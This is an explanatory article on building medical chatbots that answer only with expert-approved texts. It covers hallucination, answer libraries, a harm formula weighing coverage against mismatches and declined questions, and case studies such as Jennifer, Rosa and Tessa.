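# Limiting a medical chatbot to answers approved by experts

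## What a chatbot limited to approved answers is, and which errors it prevents

A medical chatbot limited to approved answers responds to health questions only with texts that a named expert or panel has written or checked before any user sees them. The answer library contains all the approved answers, each filed with the questions it should answer. If the library has no suitable answer, the chatbot declines to answer and shows a fixed reply, called the fallback, which ideally directs the person to someone who can help.

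Language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, compose new text by predicting plausible continuations, and they sometimes present false statements as fact. Researchers call this hallucination, and in medicine an invented dose can injure someone. The restriction is meant to prevent such errors. A chatbot that can only display approved answers cannot invent a dose, but it can still cause harm. The approved answer may be wrong or may not suit the person asking, and someone the chatbot declines to answer may go on to do something dangerous.

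### One question, four designs

Suppose someone asks what to do in an asthma attack. *Asthma attacks*, an emergency advice page from the British charity Asthma + Lung UK, advises adults with a blue reliever inhaler to sit up, take one puff every 30 to 60 seconds, up to ten puffs, and call 999 if they feel worse at any point or no better after ten. Adults with a MART inhaler, which combines a daily preventer and a reliever in one device, should take one puff every one to three minutes, up to six. Anyone without a reliever to hand should call 999 straight away. Children have a separate page. The question therefore has at least four right answers, and choosing between them depends on facts that a frightened person may well not type.

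A scripted menu collects those facts first. The user taps "asthma attack", then "adult", then the type of inhaler, and reads the steps at the end of that path. Users can only tap what is on the screen, so experts can check every path in advance and no one sees unreviewed text. Bickmore, Trinh and colleagues (2018), in *Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants for Medical Information*, favour multiple-choice input for this reason, and because the visible options show people what the program can safely handle. Users still get the wrong steps if they tap the wrong inhaler, and get no answer if their problem isn't on the menu.

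With verbatim delivery from an answer library, the user types freely and software compares the message with stored questions, which the builders have sorted into intents. An intent is a group of differently worded questions that should all get the same answer, such as "how do I stop an asthma attack" and "asthma attack what now". The software scores each possible match. If the best score is below a set level, the confidence threshold, the chatbot shows the fallback; otherwise it shows the approved answer word for word. *Powering an AI Chatbot with Expert Sourcing to Support Credible Health Information* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues, 2020) describes Jennifer, a COVID-19 chatbot that worked roughly like this but could also return a follow-up question instead of an answer, depending on the software's confidence.

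Unreviewed text can enter such a system only if its builders make an exception, as Jennifer's did for statistics. Case counts changed too quickly for volunteers to keep up, so a generator pulled figures each day from sources such as the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and inserted them into question-and-answer templates. An error in the source data could have reached users without review. For all other answers, experts had reviewed the text but not the system's choice of which text to send in reply to a particular message.

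Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) can look the same to a user as a chatbot that delivers approved answers verbatim. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) defines RAG as a system that retrieves documents relevant to the question from a database, then has a language model generate a response from the question and the documents together. For the asthma question, it might fetch the charity's page and write a short paragraph tailored to the person asking, which can be much more useful than a long page. But it could also attach the ten-puff limit for a blue inhaler to the instructions for a MART inhaler, and no expert would have read that sentence before the user did. However carefully experts choose the documents, every answer contains text they haven't reviewed, because the model writes it after retrieving them. A product description like "answers based on trusted medical sources" fits both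 RAG and verbatim delivery, so anyone judging such a product needs to know whether its answers were written before the user asked the question.

In an open generative chatbot, a language model writes a new answer to any question, so no one has reviewed what the user reads. Such a chatbot might still do well on the asthma question because it can ask which inhaler the person has, which a library without follow-up questions cannot do. But in *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos, Afreen and colleagues, 2025), physicians rated 5% to 13% of answers unsafe, depending on the chatbot. The models tested were from late 2024, and their makers have since replaced them.

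Many products combine designs. One example is Tessa, a chatbot for preventing eating disorders, which a US charity withdrew in 2023 after the chatbot gave users dieting advice. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) examines an earlier version, which ran scripted conversations in a fixed order but could switch to a separate crisis module if a user's message contained certain keywords. That switch is a crude form of triage, or sorting health messages by how urgently the person needs care.

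### Why a finite library rules out hallucination

Suppose the library holds N approved answers. Whatever a user types, a chatbot with strict verbatim delivery can show only one of N + 1 texts, which are the N answers and the fallback. If experts have read all N + 1, every statement a user sees has been checked by an expert. This is true even if the software matches answers to questions badly. A program that picked answers at random would not hallucinate, although it would be useless and dangerous.

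Reviewers can read every answer in an approved library, but they can only test a sample of what a model that writes its own text might say. Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary (2021) point out in *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants* that people can say billions of different things to an assistant, in many different contexts, so testing covers only a tiny fraction of possible queries. A good test result is therefore a statistical estimate, and the next answer could still be catastrophic.

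Better training data would not eliminate errors either. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that the objectives used in training would lead a model to generate errors even if the training data contained none. In one example, DeepSeek-V3 was told to give a date only if it knew it, and it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Models have improved since that test in May 2025, but the argument is about whether errors occur at all, not how often. It also applies to models that search and retrieve, including those that use RAG. *Deep Learning for Physicists* lists several remedies, including training a model to say "I don't know" and letting it consult external sources. These should make hallucinations rarer, which may be enough for some uses, but they don't give the builder a list of everything the chatbot could ever display.

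Limiting a chatbot to approved answers guarantees only that it won't invent new falsehoods. If an expert approves an answer with the wrong dose, everyone who asks that question is told the wrong dose until somebody notices. But the mistake is in one place, so it only has to be corrected once.

### Why reviewed text can still do harm

Reviewers can check whether an answer is true by reading it, but whether it causes harm also depends on who reads it. A scripted menu has a finite number of paths and answers, so reviewers can check every combination. When users type freely, the number of possible messages is unlimited, so reviewers cannot check in advance every message that an approved answer might be paired with.

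Tessa's transcripts show that an approved reply can be harmful in the wrong context. The chatbot asked users to write about a time when they felt best about their bodies. One answered, "When I was underweight and could see my bones." The stored reply began, "It is awesome that you can recognize a moment when you felt confident". Mental health researchers had prepared the program carefully, and the sentence is harmless in itself, but in a program to prevent eating disorders in people at risk, it praised a user for feeling confident when underweight. Chan and colleagues found that the chatbot's most common problem was its limited ability to understand unanticipated user responses. They mostly addressed this by making the stored replies blander, so that fewer contexts could make them harmful, and by varying some replies with the tone of the user's message.

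Bickmore, Trinh and colleagues describe a similar failure in Woebot, a counselling program for depression that runs mainly on fixed choices. When it invited users to type their negative thoughts, a user could enter an intention to commit suicide and get the reply, "All of these thoughts are great to work on." They also cite Kokobot, which answered distressed people by reusing supportive messages that other users had written. Users found only 79% of its responses acceptable. No expert panel had vetted those messages, so the figure doesn't apply to an approved library, but it suggests how often decent human-written text can be unsuitable when software chooses who receives it.

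A person's question can also rest on a mistake. In *The hidden risks of asking AI for health advice* (Spivey), the Duke University computer scientist Monica Agrawal describes answers that are technically correct but medically inappropriate because they lack context. Some people ask what dose of a named drug to take for a condition when they may have the wrong diagnosis or the wrong drug. If they do, an approved answer giving the standard dose would be accurate but would help them take a drug that is wrong for them.

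In their 2021 paper, Bickmore and colleagues conclude that systems built to give medical advice should not accept free text, which would rule out most of what people now call chatbots. Matching software has improved a great deal since then, which weakens their case, but their point that testing can cover very little applies to good software too. With menus, a person whose problem isn't listed has no way to describe it.

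### Counting the harm

To compare designs, or two versions of one chatbot, a builder needs to put these errors on one scale. Every question ends in one of three ways: the chatbot gives the right approved answer, gives a wrong one, or gives none. Let *c* be the share of questions that get an answer and *m* the share of those answers that don't fit. The three outcomes then have shares c(1 − m), cm and 1 − c, which add up to 1. Multiplying each share by the average harm that follows from it gives the expected harm per question:

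$$H = c\,[(1-m)\,h_a + m\,h_m] + (1-c)\,h_d$$

- **Coverage, c,** is the share of users' questions to which the chatbot gives an answer, right or wrong. An asthma library with no text on children's attacks loses coverage each time it declines a parent's question.
- **The mismatch share, m,** is the share of answered questions where an approved answer goes to a question it does not fit. A MART user who gets the blue-inhaler steps is a mismatch.
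- **Harm from a correctly matched answer, h_a,** arises when the text is faulty, outdated or misread. Asthma UK's *Asthma attacks*, an older version of the charity's page, advised repeating the puffs if the ambulance took longer than 15 minutes; the current advice is to repeat them after 10. A library that copied the old page and never updated it would still give the longer wait. Likewise, a stored text that treats a blue reliever as sufficient for mild asthma would contradict Asthma + Lung UK's *Reliever inhalers*, which warns against relying on a blue reliever alone.
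- **Harm from a mismatch, h_m,** can be far removed from the question. When a participant in the 2018 study by Bickmore, Trinh and colleagues asked Google Assistant what to take for a hangover, it read out advice from Planned Parenthood about cramps and misoprostol, a drug used in abortions. The participant decided to take an over-the-counter painkiller like Motrin. The scenario involved taking Tylenol before drinking, and the study's clinicians rated the potential harm as severe.
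- **Harm from getting no answer, h_d,** includes whatever the person does next. Another participant wanted to know whether ginseng was safe alongside Coumadin, a blood thinner. Alexa defined both words, then failed on the last query with an apology that it didn't know. The participant concluded that ginseng was probably safe, a decision the clinicians judged potentially fatal.

An answer counts as a mismatch here if it doesn't fit the person's situation and a follow-up question could have revealed that, even if it fits the words they typed. For example, the blue-inhaler text fits the words "asthma attack help", but it is a mismatch if the person who typed them has a MART inhaler. A laboratory test that scores matches on wording alone will therefore underestimate *m*.

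In these terms, restricting a chatbot to approved answers removes one cause of bad answers, fresh invention, and the price appears in *m* and in the questions that go unanswered. The two are linked. Raising the confidence threshold usually lowers *m*, because weak matches drop out, but it lowers *c* as well. For a single doubtful question, let *p* be the probability that the best match is wrong. Answering does less expected harm than declining when (1 − p)h_a + p·h_m is smaller than h_d. Provided a mismatch is worse than a correct match, this comes to

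$$p < \frac{h_d - h_a}{h_m - h_a}$$

with all three harms taken for that kind of question. If someone asks about vitamin brands, silence costs almost nothing and the chatbot should decline unless the match is nearly certain. For a person who is struggling to breathe, silence may be the worst outcome, and a less certain match can be worth showing. Or the builder can write a fallback that says to call 999 for breathing trouble, which reduces h_d directly.

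The formula needs a unit of harm, and choosing it is partly a moral decision. Bickmore, Trinh and colleagues used a scale from 0 for no harm to 4 for death. Averaging those scores would make one death equal to four mild injuries, which few people would accept, so the weights have to be chosen separately. An average can also stay low despite a rare disaster if thousands of other exchanges are harmless.

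### From scripted programs to language models

The earliest program of this type was ELIZA, from the 1960s. It imitated a psychotherapist by matching simple patterns in what users typed and replying with questions, to show how easily people could believe they were having a human-like conversation. Most health programs that researchers built for patients instead restricted what users could enter. Automated telephone systems took touch-tone input and covered diet, smoking, medication and chronic illnesses such as asthma and diabetes. Later programs with on-screen choices counselled women planning a pregnancy and patients taking medicine for an irregular heartbeat.

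Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant then let millions of people ask spoken questions in their own words, and by 2018 Amazon listed 78 medical add-ons for Alexa. In the 2018 study, 54 participants were given written medication and emergency scenarios, asked the three assistants about them in their own words, and reported what they would do. Participants settled on an action in 168 of 394 tasks. An internist and a pharmacist judged that 49 of those actions could have caused harm, including 27 that could have caused death. The researchers deliberately wrote scenarios beyond the assistants' abilities, so the figures show what can go wrong but are a poor guide to how often it does in everyday use.

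The differences between the assistants are more useful for thinking about restriction. Alexa left participants without an action in 92% of tasks and led to potential harm in 1.4%. Siri did so in 22% and led to potential harm in 21%, and Google Assistant was between them on both measures. Among tasks where participants chose an action, potential harm was more common with Google Assistant (20 of 57) than with Siri (27 of 100), and Siri's total was higher because it answered more often. Participants also liked Siri best and said they were most likely to follow its recommendations. Alexa's low rate of potential harm is partly due to the scoring, because the clinicians rated only the actions that participants reported, so a person who gave up on an emergency question added nothing to the harm count. This scoring amounts to setting h_d in the formula close to zero for everyone who gave up.

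*A Question-Entailment Approach to Question Answering* (2019) describes a system that answers a new medical question by finding similar ones with known answers. It also suggests restricting what such systems may answer. For instance, a classifier could detect requests for a diagnosis and warn the user about the danger of looking for one online.

The answer library had a large practical trial during the pandemic. The chatbot Jennifer went live in early March 2020 and answered over 2,000 questions in six months. More than 150 scientists and health professionals around the world contributed to it, and their answers went through a two-stage check. In their paper on the project, Xiao and colleagues write that a language model such as GPT-3 is of limited use for questions about a new crisis because its knowledge comes from earlier training and it tends to hallucinate. Volunteers said in interviews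 that updating obsolete content was one of the main difficulties, so the library also had a problem with new knowledge, though a more visible one.

After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, it soon became common to ask general chatbots about health. According to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), more than 300 million people a week now ask ChatGPT health questions. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, found that 29% of US adults use AI tools for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that 25% of US adults use chatbots to work out what is causing symptoms and 15% use them for triage, to help decide whether to see a doctor.

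Some of these people have few alternatives. In a KFF poll from March 2026, 19% gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason for using AI tools for health information, and 18% gave not having a regular provider. A fallback that tells them to ask their doctor doesn't help them much, and they can ask an open generative chatbot on the same phone. The harm from declining a question in 2026 therefore depends partly on how good that chatbot's answer is.

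## Choosing which questions to cover

The chatbot can only answer questions covered by its library of approved answers, so somebody has to decide which questions to include. The experts who write the answers don't always know what users will ask.

### Finding out what people ask

The quickest method is to ask clinic staff. In *Development and Early Feasibility of Chatbots for Educating Patients With Lung Cancer*, Kataoka, Takemura and colleagues (2021) collected 246 questions from 15 health workers at one hospital for a Japanese chatbot about lung cancer. They sorted these into 75 categories and found seven more in outside sources. When 11 patients and one caregiver tried the chatbot, 8 of their 60 questions weren't matched to a suitable category. The library had no answer to six of these, and the software failed to find an existing answer to the other two. The staff had foreseen most of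 what this very small group asked. But the seven people who filled in a survey gave the chatbot an average of only 2.7 out of 5.

The questions for Rosa, a Norwegian chatbot about hereditary breast and ovarian cancer, also came first from staff. *Ask Rosa* (Siglen, Vetti and colleagues, 2021) describes six workshops with 58 employees of four genetics departments. Two patients then reviewed the questions and added ones they thought were missing. The researchers concede that these patients were experts too, since both had already been through genetic counselling and preventive surgery.

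Recordings of appointments capture what patients and staff say. Chavez-Yenter, Kimball and colleagues (2021), in *Patient Interactions With an Automated Conversational Agent Delivering Pretest Genetics Education*, used recorded counselling visits to script a US chatbot for people considering a genetic test for cancer risk. In their small trial, users typed 11 questions of their own, five of them about cost or insurance. *Bridging Technology and Pretest Genetic Services* (Yi, Kaiser-Jackson and colleagues, 2025) analyses a later, larger trial of the chatbot. Users in that trial typed 62 questions, 17 of them about cost and insurance cover and 15 about logistics, such as how long results take. None of the nine optional topics on the chatbot's menu covered costs, insurance or logistics.

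Helpline logs are useful because people wrote them in their own words, with no menu to steer them. For *Participatory Development and Pilot Testing of an Adolescent Health Promotion Chatbot*, Maenhout, Peuters and colleagues (2021) read 319 chat threads from a Belgian youth helpline and held focus groups with 36 adolescents. Six girls then spent a week asking a prototype about sleep, and it failed on 37 of their questions, on topics such as snoring, naps and dreams. Helpline logs may miss some of these topics, since presumably few teenagers contact a helpline about snoring.

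Search engines and public forums capture questions from more people. In May 2020, Wei, Huang and colleagues gathered questions from 13 sources, including Google, Quora and the question pages of official bodies, for *What Are People Asking About COVID-19?* (2020). They grouped questions that a single answer could satisfy. Of the groups that appeared in at least two unofficial sources, 54.2% had no answer on any official page. The unanswered questions included whether the virus had mutated and whether it came from a laboratory. Of the questions on the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention page, 44.6% matched none from the other sources.

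A language model can also produce a plausible list of questions in seconds, but these questions reflect its training data and may not be what patients worry about. For this reason, *Assessing the validity of ChatGPT-4o and Google Gemini Advanced*, a study of questions about root-canal treatment, checked its model-generated list against Google search trends.

Once a chatbot is running, its own log becomes the most direct source of questions to cover. VIRA, a chatbot about COVID-19 vaccines, started with questions from Twitter, public forums and existing question pages. Its builders then added new ones as users typed them, eventually reaching 181 intents (Gretz, Toledo and colleagues, 2022, *Benchmark Data and Evaluation Framework for Intent Discovery Around COVID-19 Vaccine Hesitancy*).

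Someone has to read the unanswered questions one by one, because a fallback reply can mean either that the library has no answer or that the software failed to find it. *Development and Nationwide Multicentre Evaluation of Guideline-Grounded Large Language Model Chatbots* covers ten rheumatology chatbots that use language models to answer from clinical guidelines. The chatbots declined 263 questions, and rheumatologists judged that the guidelines contained answers to 45 of them. The other 218 show what people asked about that the guidelines didn't cover.

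The list of unanswered questions still leaves out mismatches, because the chatbot did give an answer. It also leaves out questions that people would have asked if they hadn't given up. In the Belgian chatbot's later pilot, 40 of 60 users asked nothing more after a wrong answer.

### Ranking by frequency and harm

Every answer takes expert time to write, check and keep current, so the questions need ranking. The obvious way is by how often people ask them, which patients can help to judge. For *Comparing the Accuracy of ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, and Gemini 2.5 Flash*, five Indonesian patients who have long experience of lupus and counsel others ranked 40 candidate questions, which the researchers narrowed to 20. But ranking by frequency or apparent relevance doesn't account for the consequences of a wrong answer.

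The harm formula from the previous section can supply that. Let *f* be the share of all questions that ask a particular thing. If the library answers it instead of declining, the expected harm falls by

$$G = f\,[\,h_d - (1-m)\,h_a - m\,h_m\,]$$

where *m* and the three harms apply to that question alone. The term in brackets is the harm of getting no answer minus the harm to expect from an answer, including the chance that it goes to the wrong person. If *G* is negative, the question should stay out of the library however often people ask it.

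Here is how this might look for an asthma chatbot, with invented numbers and an arbitrary scale of harm:

| Question | Times asked per 1,000 | Harm if unanswered | Expected harm if answered | Harm avoided per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How do I clean my inhaler? | 40 | 1 | 0.5 | 20 |
| Can I take ibuprofen? | 10 | 10 | 3 | 70 |
| What dose of steroid tablets should my child take? | 5 | 20 | 30 | −50 |

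Ranking an asthma chatbot's questions by how often people ask them puts inhaler cleaning first, while ranking them by harm avoided puts ibuprofen first, because it can trigger attacks in some people with asthma. The question about steroid doses is left out because the right dose depends on the child, and a wrong dose can do more harm than a referral to a doctor or pharmacist.

A message log can show how often people ask each question, but the harms are guesses, and a panel of clinicians will probably find it easier to agree on a few rough bands of harm than on numbers. Emergencies need to be considered separately. A question about crushing chest pain may come up only once in several thousand messages, so a builder who works down a list by frequency would never reach it.

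### Why coverage rises ever more slowly

A few questions come up constantly and a great many come up once, a pattern known as a long tail. Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000 messages. The most common question accounts for 200 of them, the second for half as many, the third for a third as many, and so on until 83 different questions account for all 1,000. If the builder writes answers in order of frequency and the software matches every message perfectly, coverage grows like this:

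| Answers in the library | Messages covered | Messages gained per answer added since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 457 | 91 |
| 10 | 586 | 26 |
| 20 | 720 | 13 |
| 40 | 856 | 7 |
| 80 | 993 | 3 |

Once the library has five answers, each doubling of its size adds 13 or 14 percentage points of coverage. The fortieth answer takes as much work to write and review as the first but serves five people instead of 200.

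Real lists have a longer tail of rare questions. Wei and colleagues had 1,441 questions, not counting some they wrote themselves. Of these, 1,075 fell into 207 groups of two or more, and the other 366 matched nothing else. So 207 answers would have covered 75% of the questions, and the last 25% would have needed another 366. These are counts of questions on websites, which only roughly reflect how many people ask each one. VIRA's log is closer to real demand, and common questions make up a similarly large share of it. In July 2021, 45 of its 181 intents made up about 80% of the messages that the software recognised with confidence. That figure excludes messages it didn't recognise, many of which were probably rare questions.

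Early in Rosa's history, fallbacks dropped from 43% to 13% while its builders increased the library from 67 answers to 144. This seems to be faster progress, but there is no way to tell how much of it came from new answers. The builders also raised the number of stored question wordings from 500 to 2,256, which helps the software recognise questions the library could already answer, and the figures come from informal tests at different stages.

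### Rosa's first study: clicks and typed questions

Rosa gives only answers that genetic counsellors and geneticists wrote in advance. In *Evaluation of the Rosa Chatbot Providing Genetic Information to Patients at Risk*, the first of two studies with patients, Siglen, Vetti and colleagues (2023) invited 175 healthy people with a family risk of breast or ovarian cancer to use Rosa before and after genetic counselling. Of the 884 commands users made, 724 were clicks on questions or topics that Rosa suggested, and 160 were questions that users typed.

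The paper gives an overall fallback rate of 9.7%, which is close to the 10% that, according to *Ask Rosa*, chatbot companies generally treat as the acceptable limit. But all the fallbacks came from typed questions. Rosa had no answer to 85 of those 160, or 53.1%. A click can't fail in this way, because the builders have already attached an answer to every button, so the overall rate is just the typed failure rate diluted by clicks:

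$$0.18 \times 53.1\% + 0.82 \times 0\% \approx 9.6\%$$

If the same users had typed half of their questions and Rosa had performed equally badly, the headline figure would have been about 27%, with no change to the software or the library.

The mismatch rate has the same problem, because it combines clicks and typed questions. The researchers later put it at 1.8% for this group, or about 15 answers. A click brings up the answer written for it, so nearly all of the 15 must have been replies to typed questions. Only 75 typed questions got a reply. By this estimate, Rosa gave the wrong answer to about one in five of those, and fewer than 40% of all typed questions got the right answer.

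All 16 people interviewed praised the menu of suggested questions, because it is hard to know what to ask about an unfamiliar subject. Several also said that Rosa was unreliable with questions they wrote themselves, and users mostly avoided this problem by clicking suggestions instead. The headline rate therefore improved when people stopped typing their own questions. Anyone judging a chatbot that accepts both kinds of input should ask for separate failure rates for typed and clicked questions.

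Clicks are also weak evidence of what people want to know, since users can only click on what the builder thought to offer. In the US genetic testing trial, 302 of the 391 people who finished the chat opened the menu item on the basics of genetics. A builder looking only at clicks would have concluded that people wanted more biology and would not have learned that they were worried about cost.

### Rosa's second study: new patients, new questions

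Between December 2023 and May 2024, hospitals in western Norway offered the Rosa chatbot to 335 people who were newly diagnosed with breast or ovarian cancer and were having a genetic test. In *Patients' and healthcare professionals' experiences with implementing the Rosa chatbot*, Siglen, Vetti and colleagues (2025) report that Rosa's accuracy fell from 88.7% to 80.1% with these patients, while fallbacks rose from 9.7% to 13.3% and mismatches from 1.8% to 7.5%.

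The researchers attribute the worse rates to these patients asking about other things. Rosa covers inherited risk, testing and what relatives should know. Someone with a new diagnosis also wants to know about prognosis, treatment and surgery, but Rosa's library had nothing written for people who already have cancer. This explanation is plausible but may be incomplete. The paper doesn't separate typed questions from clicks, and if the cancer patients typed more, that would also have made the rates worse.

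The published percentages also need some care. Rosa gave 1,140 answers, of which 152 were fallbacks and 74 were mismatches, so 914 were right. Dividing by 1,140 gives 13.3% fallbacks and 80.2% right answers, close to the published figures. But 74 out of 1,140 is 6.5%, not 7.5%. The published figure fits only if the fallbacks are left out of the denominator:

$$\frac{74}{1140-152} = \frac{74}{988} \approx 7.5\%$$

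Both percentages are useful. In the harm formula, 7.5% is *m*, the share of answered questions that got the wrong answer, and 6.5% is *cm*, the share of all questions that did. But they can't be combined with the other two rates as parts of one total, and the three published figures add up to 100.9%. There was one mismatch for every four or five times someone opened the app.

### Narrow or broad scope

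Rosa's builders chose a narrow subject and covered it thoroughly, which is common in this field. *Metrics Used for the Evaluation of Chatbots Providing Cancer Genetic Risk Assessment* reviews 14 studies, and only one study's chatbot offered education both before and after the genetic test.

A narrow library is small enough for a few specialists to check properly and keep up to date. Even a single subject can need a lot of answers, as VIRA's 181 intents on vaccines show, and a library for general medicine would need many times more. A chatbot for a single clinic can also answer practical questions that a national service can't, such as what a test costs there and when the results will arrive. One of the Norwegian patients learned from Rosa that her results could take six to eight weeks.

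Patients ask chatbots about many subjects. *Readability of Chatbot Responses in Prostate Cancer and Urological Care* sorted 231 patients' conversations with a chatbot by theme. Follow-up care was the most common theme but accounted for only 18.6%, while the biology of the disease and the steps of a procedure accounted for 16.9% each. A library of approved answers that covered only procedures would have been little use in most of those conversations.

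Whether a chatbot's scope is too narrow depends on who uses it. Rosa's scope suited healthy relatives reasonably well and cancer patients less well. The researchers suggest adding material on the patient's own diagnosis. This would help, but it would also bring in treatment and prognosis, where a general text is least likely to fit the person reading it.

### Leaving out diagnosis, dosing and personal advice

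An expert who approves an answer in advance doesn't know the person who will read it. This hardly matters for an explanation of how a gene passes from parent to child, which is the same for everyone. But the right dose can depend on weight, kidney function and other medicines, and a diagnosis can depend on an examination. In the ranking formula, questions about doses and diagnoses have a high *m* and a high *h_m*, so many of them get a negative score.

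Patients and professionals seem to have similar views on where chatbots are useful. Siglen and colleagues (2023) cite interviews by Luca and colleagues about uses for chatbots in genetics. Interviewees favoured moderately difficult tasks, such as explaining a disease or the next steps in a process. They thought other tools worked better for simple jobs like booking an appointment, and that a chatbot might misunderstand complex personal questions or answer them wrongly. The interviews collected opinions about chatbots in general and did not test one.

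However, these exclusions can remove many questions. In the Japanese lung cancer project, staff collected 246 questions, of which 54 were about changes in the patient's condition, 39 about medicines and 20 about prognosis. Not all of these ask for a diagnosis or a dose, but a builder who excluded all three subjects would lose 46% of the list. Kikuchi and colleagues also found in their US survey that people commonly use chatbots to work out what is causing symptoms, which a library without diagnosis can't help with.

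The answers that remain can also feel impersonal. One cancer patient told Rosa's researchers, "It's not about me it's about anyone." Some of the doctors and nurses worried that patients would read the general answers, think they knew everything they needed to, and not call.

A builder can still cover part of an excluded question by splitting it in two. The library can explain what a drug is for, why doses differ and who can change them, while leaving the dose itself to a doctor or pharmacist. It also helps to give each excluded subject its own intent. If the library holds nothing about cancer surgery, a patient who asks about her operation may get the closest available text, perhaps one on preventive surgery for healthy women. A separate intent can help the software recognise her question as one it mustn't answer and refer her to her surgical team.

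### Telling users the scope at the start

People who don't know what a chatbot covers have to guess. In an early usability test of Rosa, Siglen and colleagues found that some testers wrote long explanations because they thought this would help the chatbot understand, while others typed single keywords to see which answers existed. Both habits made failures more likely. The testers were frustrated at not knowing what the chatbot covered, and all of them suggested a list of frequent questions, so the builders added one.

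Telling users what a chatbot covers doesn't seem to do much by itself to keep their questions within scope. The Norwegian cancer patients knew that Rosa didn't deal with treatment but asked about it anyway. In the Belgian pilot, the researchers told adolescents that the chatbot covered four health topics, but some asked about the chatbot itself, such as whether it got enough sleep. Of the 307 questions the researchers logged, 187 were small talk and only 68 were about healthy living or mental well-being.

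Showing the chatbot's scope as topics people can tap appears to have more effect. Vik, a French chatbot for people with breast cancer, offers new users a list of the topics it can talk about and follows each answer with suggestions. *When Chatbots Meet Patients* (Chaix, Bibault and colleagues, 2019) reports that patients in focus groups liked the suggestions because these led them to information they wouldn't have thought to ask for. The US genetic testing chatbot explained its purpose and its buttons at the start, then led people through a script with optional topics. Among those who finished, 86% opened at least one optional topic and only 10.5% typed a question. Nearly everything they typed was about the test or the service around it.

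Those users were adults with a real decision to make, while the Belgian users were teenagers trying out an app through their schools, so the layout can't explain all of the difference. None of these studies compared people who saw the scope with similar people who didn't. A builder could easily do that by showing the list of topics to a random half of new users and comparing what the two groups type.

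## Choosing the sources and approving the answers

Once the builders have chosen a question, someone has to write an answer that the chatbot will send to users without anyone reviewing it at that point. This takes more people and hours than the answer's length suggests, and reviewers can miss a flaw in the source at every later check.

### Producing one approved answer

For the ibuprofen question on the asthma list, a writer with medical training first finds a source and records its title, version and date, so that a colleague can later check whether it has changed. The writer then drafts an answer, which might explain that ibuprofen and similar painkillers can bring on asthma symptoms in some people, that anyone who has reacted to one should avoid them, and that anyone who is unsure should ask a pharmacist first. The writer also notes that the answer is for adults and doesn't cover pregnancy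 or kidney disease, where ibuprofen carries other risks.

A second clinician has to open the source and check the draft against it, because a paragraph that is missing a condition can still read well.

Next, an editor puts the answer into plain language, which can introduce new errors. For example, "Some people with asthma should avoid ibuprofen" could become "Avoid ibuprofen if you have asthma", which is wrong for the many people with asthma who take it safely. The second clinician therefore needs to read the text again after the last edit. A team in a hurry may be tempted to skip this because the changes seem to affect only the style.

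Testers then ask the question in several wordings to see whether the chatbot finds the answer. They also repeat older questions, because the chatbot can start giving the new answer to questions it doesn't fit. Finally, a named person releases the answer and sets a date for its next review. An answer about ibuprofen may not need review for a year, but one about a quarantine rule may need it within days.

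### Jennifer's four roles and two checks

The COVID-19 chatbot Jennifer shows how this works with a large group of volunteers. Xiao and colleagues divided the work into four roles:

| Role | Work |
|---|---|
| Admins | Recruit and coordinate volunteers, collect unanswered questions, check finished answers and release them |
| Curators | Research questions, write answers with supporting evidence and replace obsolete answers |
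| Helpers | Verify answers, make them easier to read and write alternative wordings of each question |
| Testers | Try to retrieve new answers and look for errors, outdated content and display problems |

The team gave the curator role only to a few people with verified expertise, such as health professionals and virologists. Helpers and testers could come from a wider group, including people with experience in technology or creative writing.

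Admins regularly exported the questions that Jennifer had failed to answer and turned each into a task. A curator signed up for the task, looked for reputable sources and wrote an answer. A helper then checked the answer and sent it back with a note if something was wrong. Once the helper had added other ways of asking the question, an admin loaded everything into a test version of the chatbot. Answers that passed testing went to an admin for a final check and then to the public in batches.

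Admins checked each answer first for scientific validity and then for natural language. The same admin couldn't do both, so approval didn't depend on one person alone. But with this order, an edit like the one to the ibuprofen answer could have come after the scientific check. The final check gave the team another chance to catch such an edit.

To get into the library, an answer had to be understandable to the public and acknowledge that users might be anxious. It needed evidence from reliable sources, with references or links, and at least one trusted medical expert had to verify it. Writers also had to be open about uncertainty, for example by presenting evidence from both sides.

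Some invented numbers show what a second check can achieve. Suppose 5% of 500 drafts contain a serious error and each reviewer catches 80% of the errors that reach them. One review leaves five bad answers. Two independent reviews leave one:

$$500 \times 0.05 \times 0.2 \times 0.2 = 1$$

The reviews are independent only if the reviewers wouldn't miss an error for the same reason. If both check the draft against the same incorrect guideline, both will approve the error. A second reviewer who consults a different source has some chance of noticing the error.

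### Six months of Jennifer

In the six months after Jennifer's launch in March 2020, the team recruited 159 scientists and professionals from 141 institutions. At the peak, 181 people worked on Jennifer, including staff of Juji, the company that supplied the chatbot software. By the end of August they had created over 10,000 question-answer pairs.

In that time, Jennifer answered 76% of the 2,982 questions users asked in 1,252 sessions. That figure measures how often Jennifer gave an answer, not how accurate the answers were. Xiao and colleagues' separate experiment comparing Jennifer with search engines is better evidence of whether the answers helped.

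The library had more than three question-and-answer pairs for every question users asked. Helpers wrote several wordings of each question and software filled in daily statistics, so experts probably had to write far fewer texts than there were pairs. Even so, users can't have seen most of the pairs. A team with fewer volunteers would do better to write a small library first, then use the log of unanswered questions to decide what to add.

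Xiao and colleagues interviewed nine volunteers, who said outdated content was a burden because curators had to keep following every subject they had written about. Each new answer therefore added to their future work. One volunteer said that keeping up with everything was impossible.

Software could update case counts, but rules on masks, testing and lockdowns were harder to keep current because they were scattered across government websites and a mistake could have legal consequences for users. "I don't want people to get into trouble because of our answers," said one volunteer, who wanted software that would monitor those websites and send an alert when something changed.

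Knowledge about the disease was the hardest to keep up to date. New studies appeared in many places, and curators had to decide when the evidence was strong enough to replace an answer. For example, new evidence on airborne spread came out every day without settling the matter. The volunteers also struggled to convey partial knowledge without making false statements. One way to do this is to give the current advice, say what scientists don't yet know, and date the answer.

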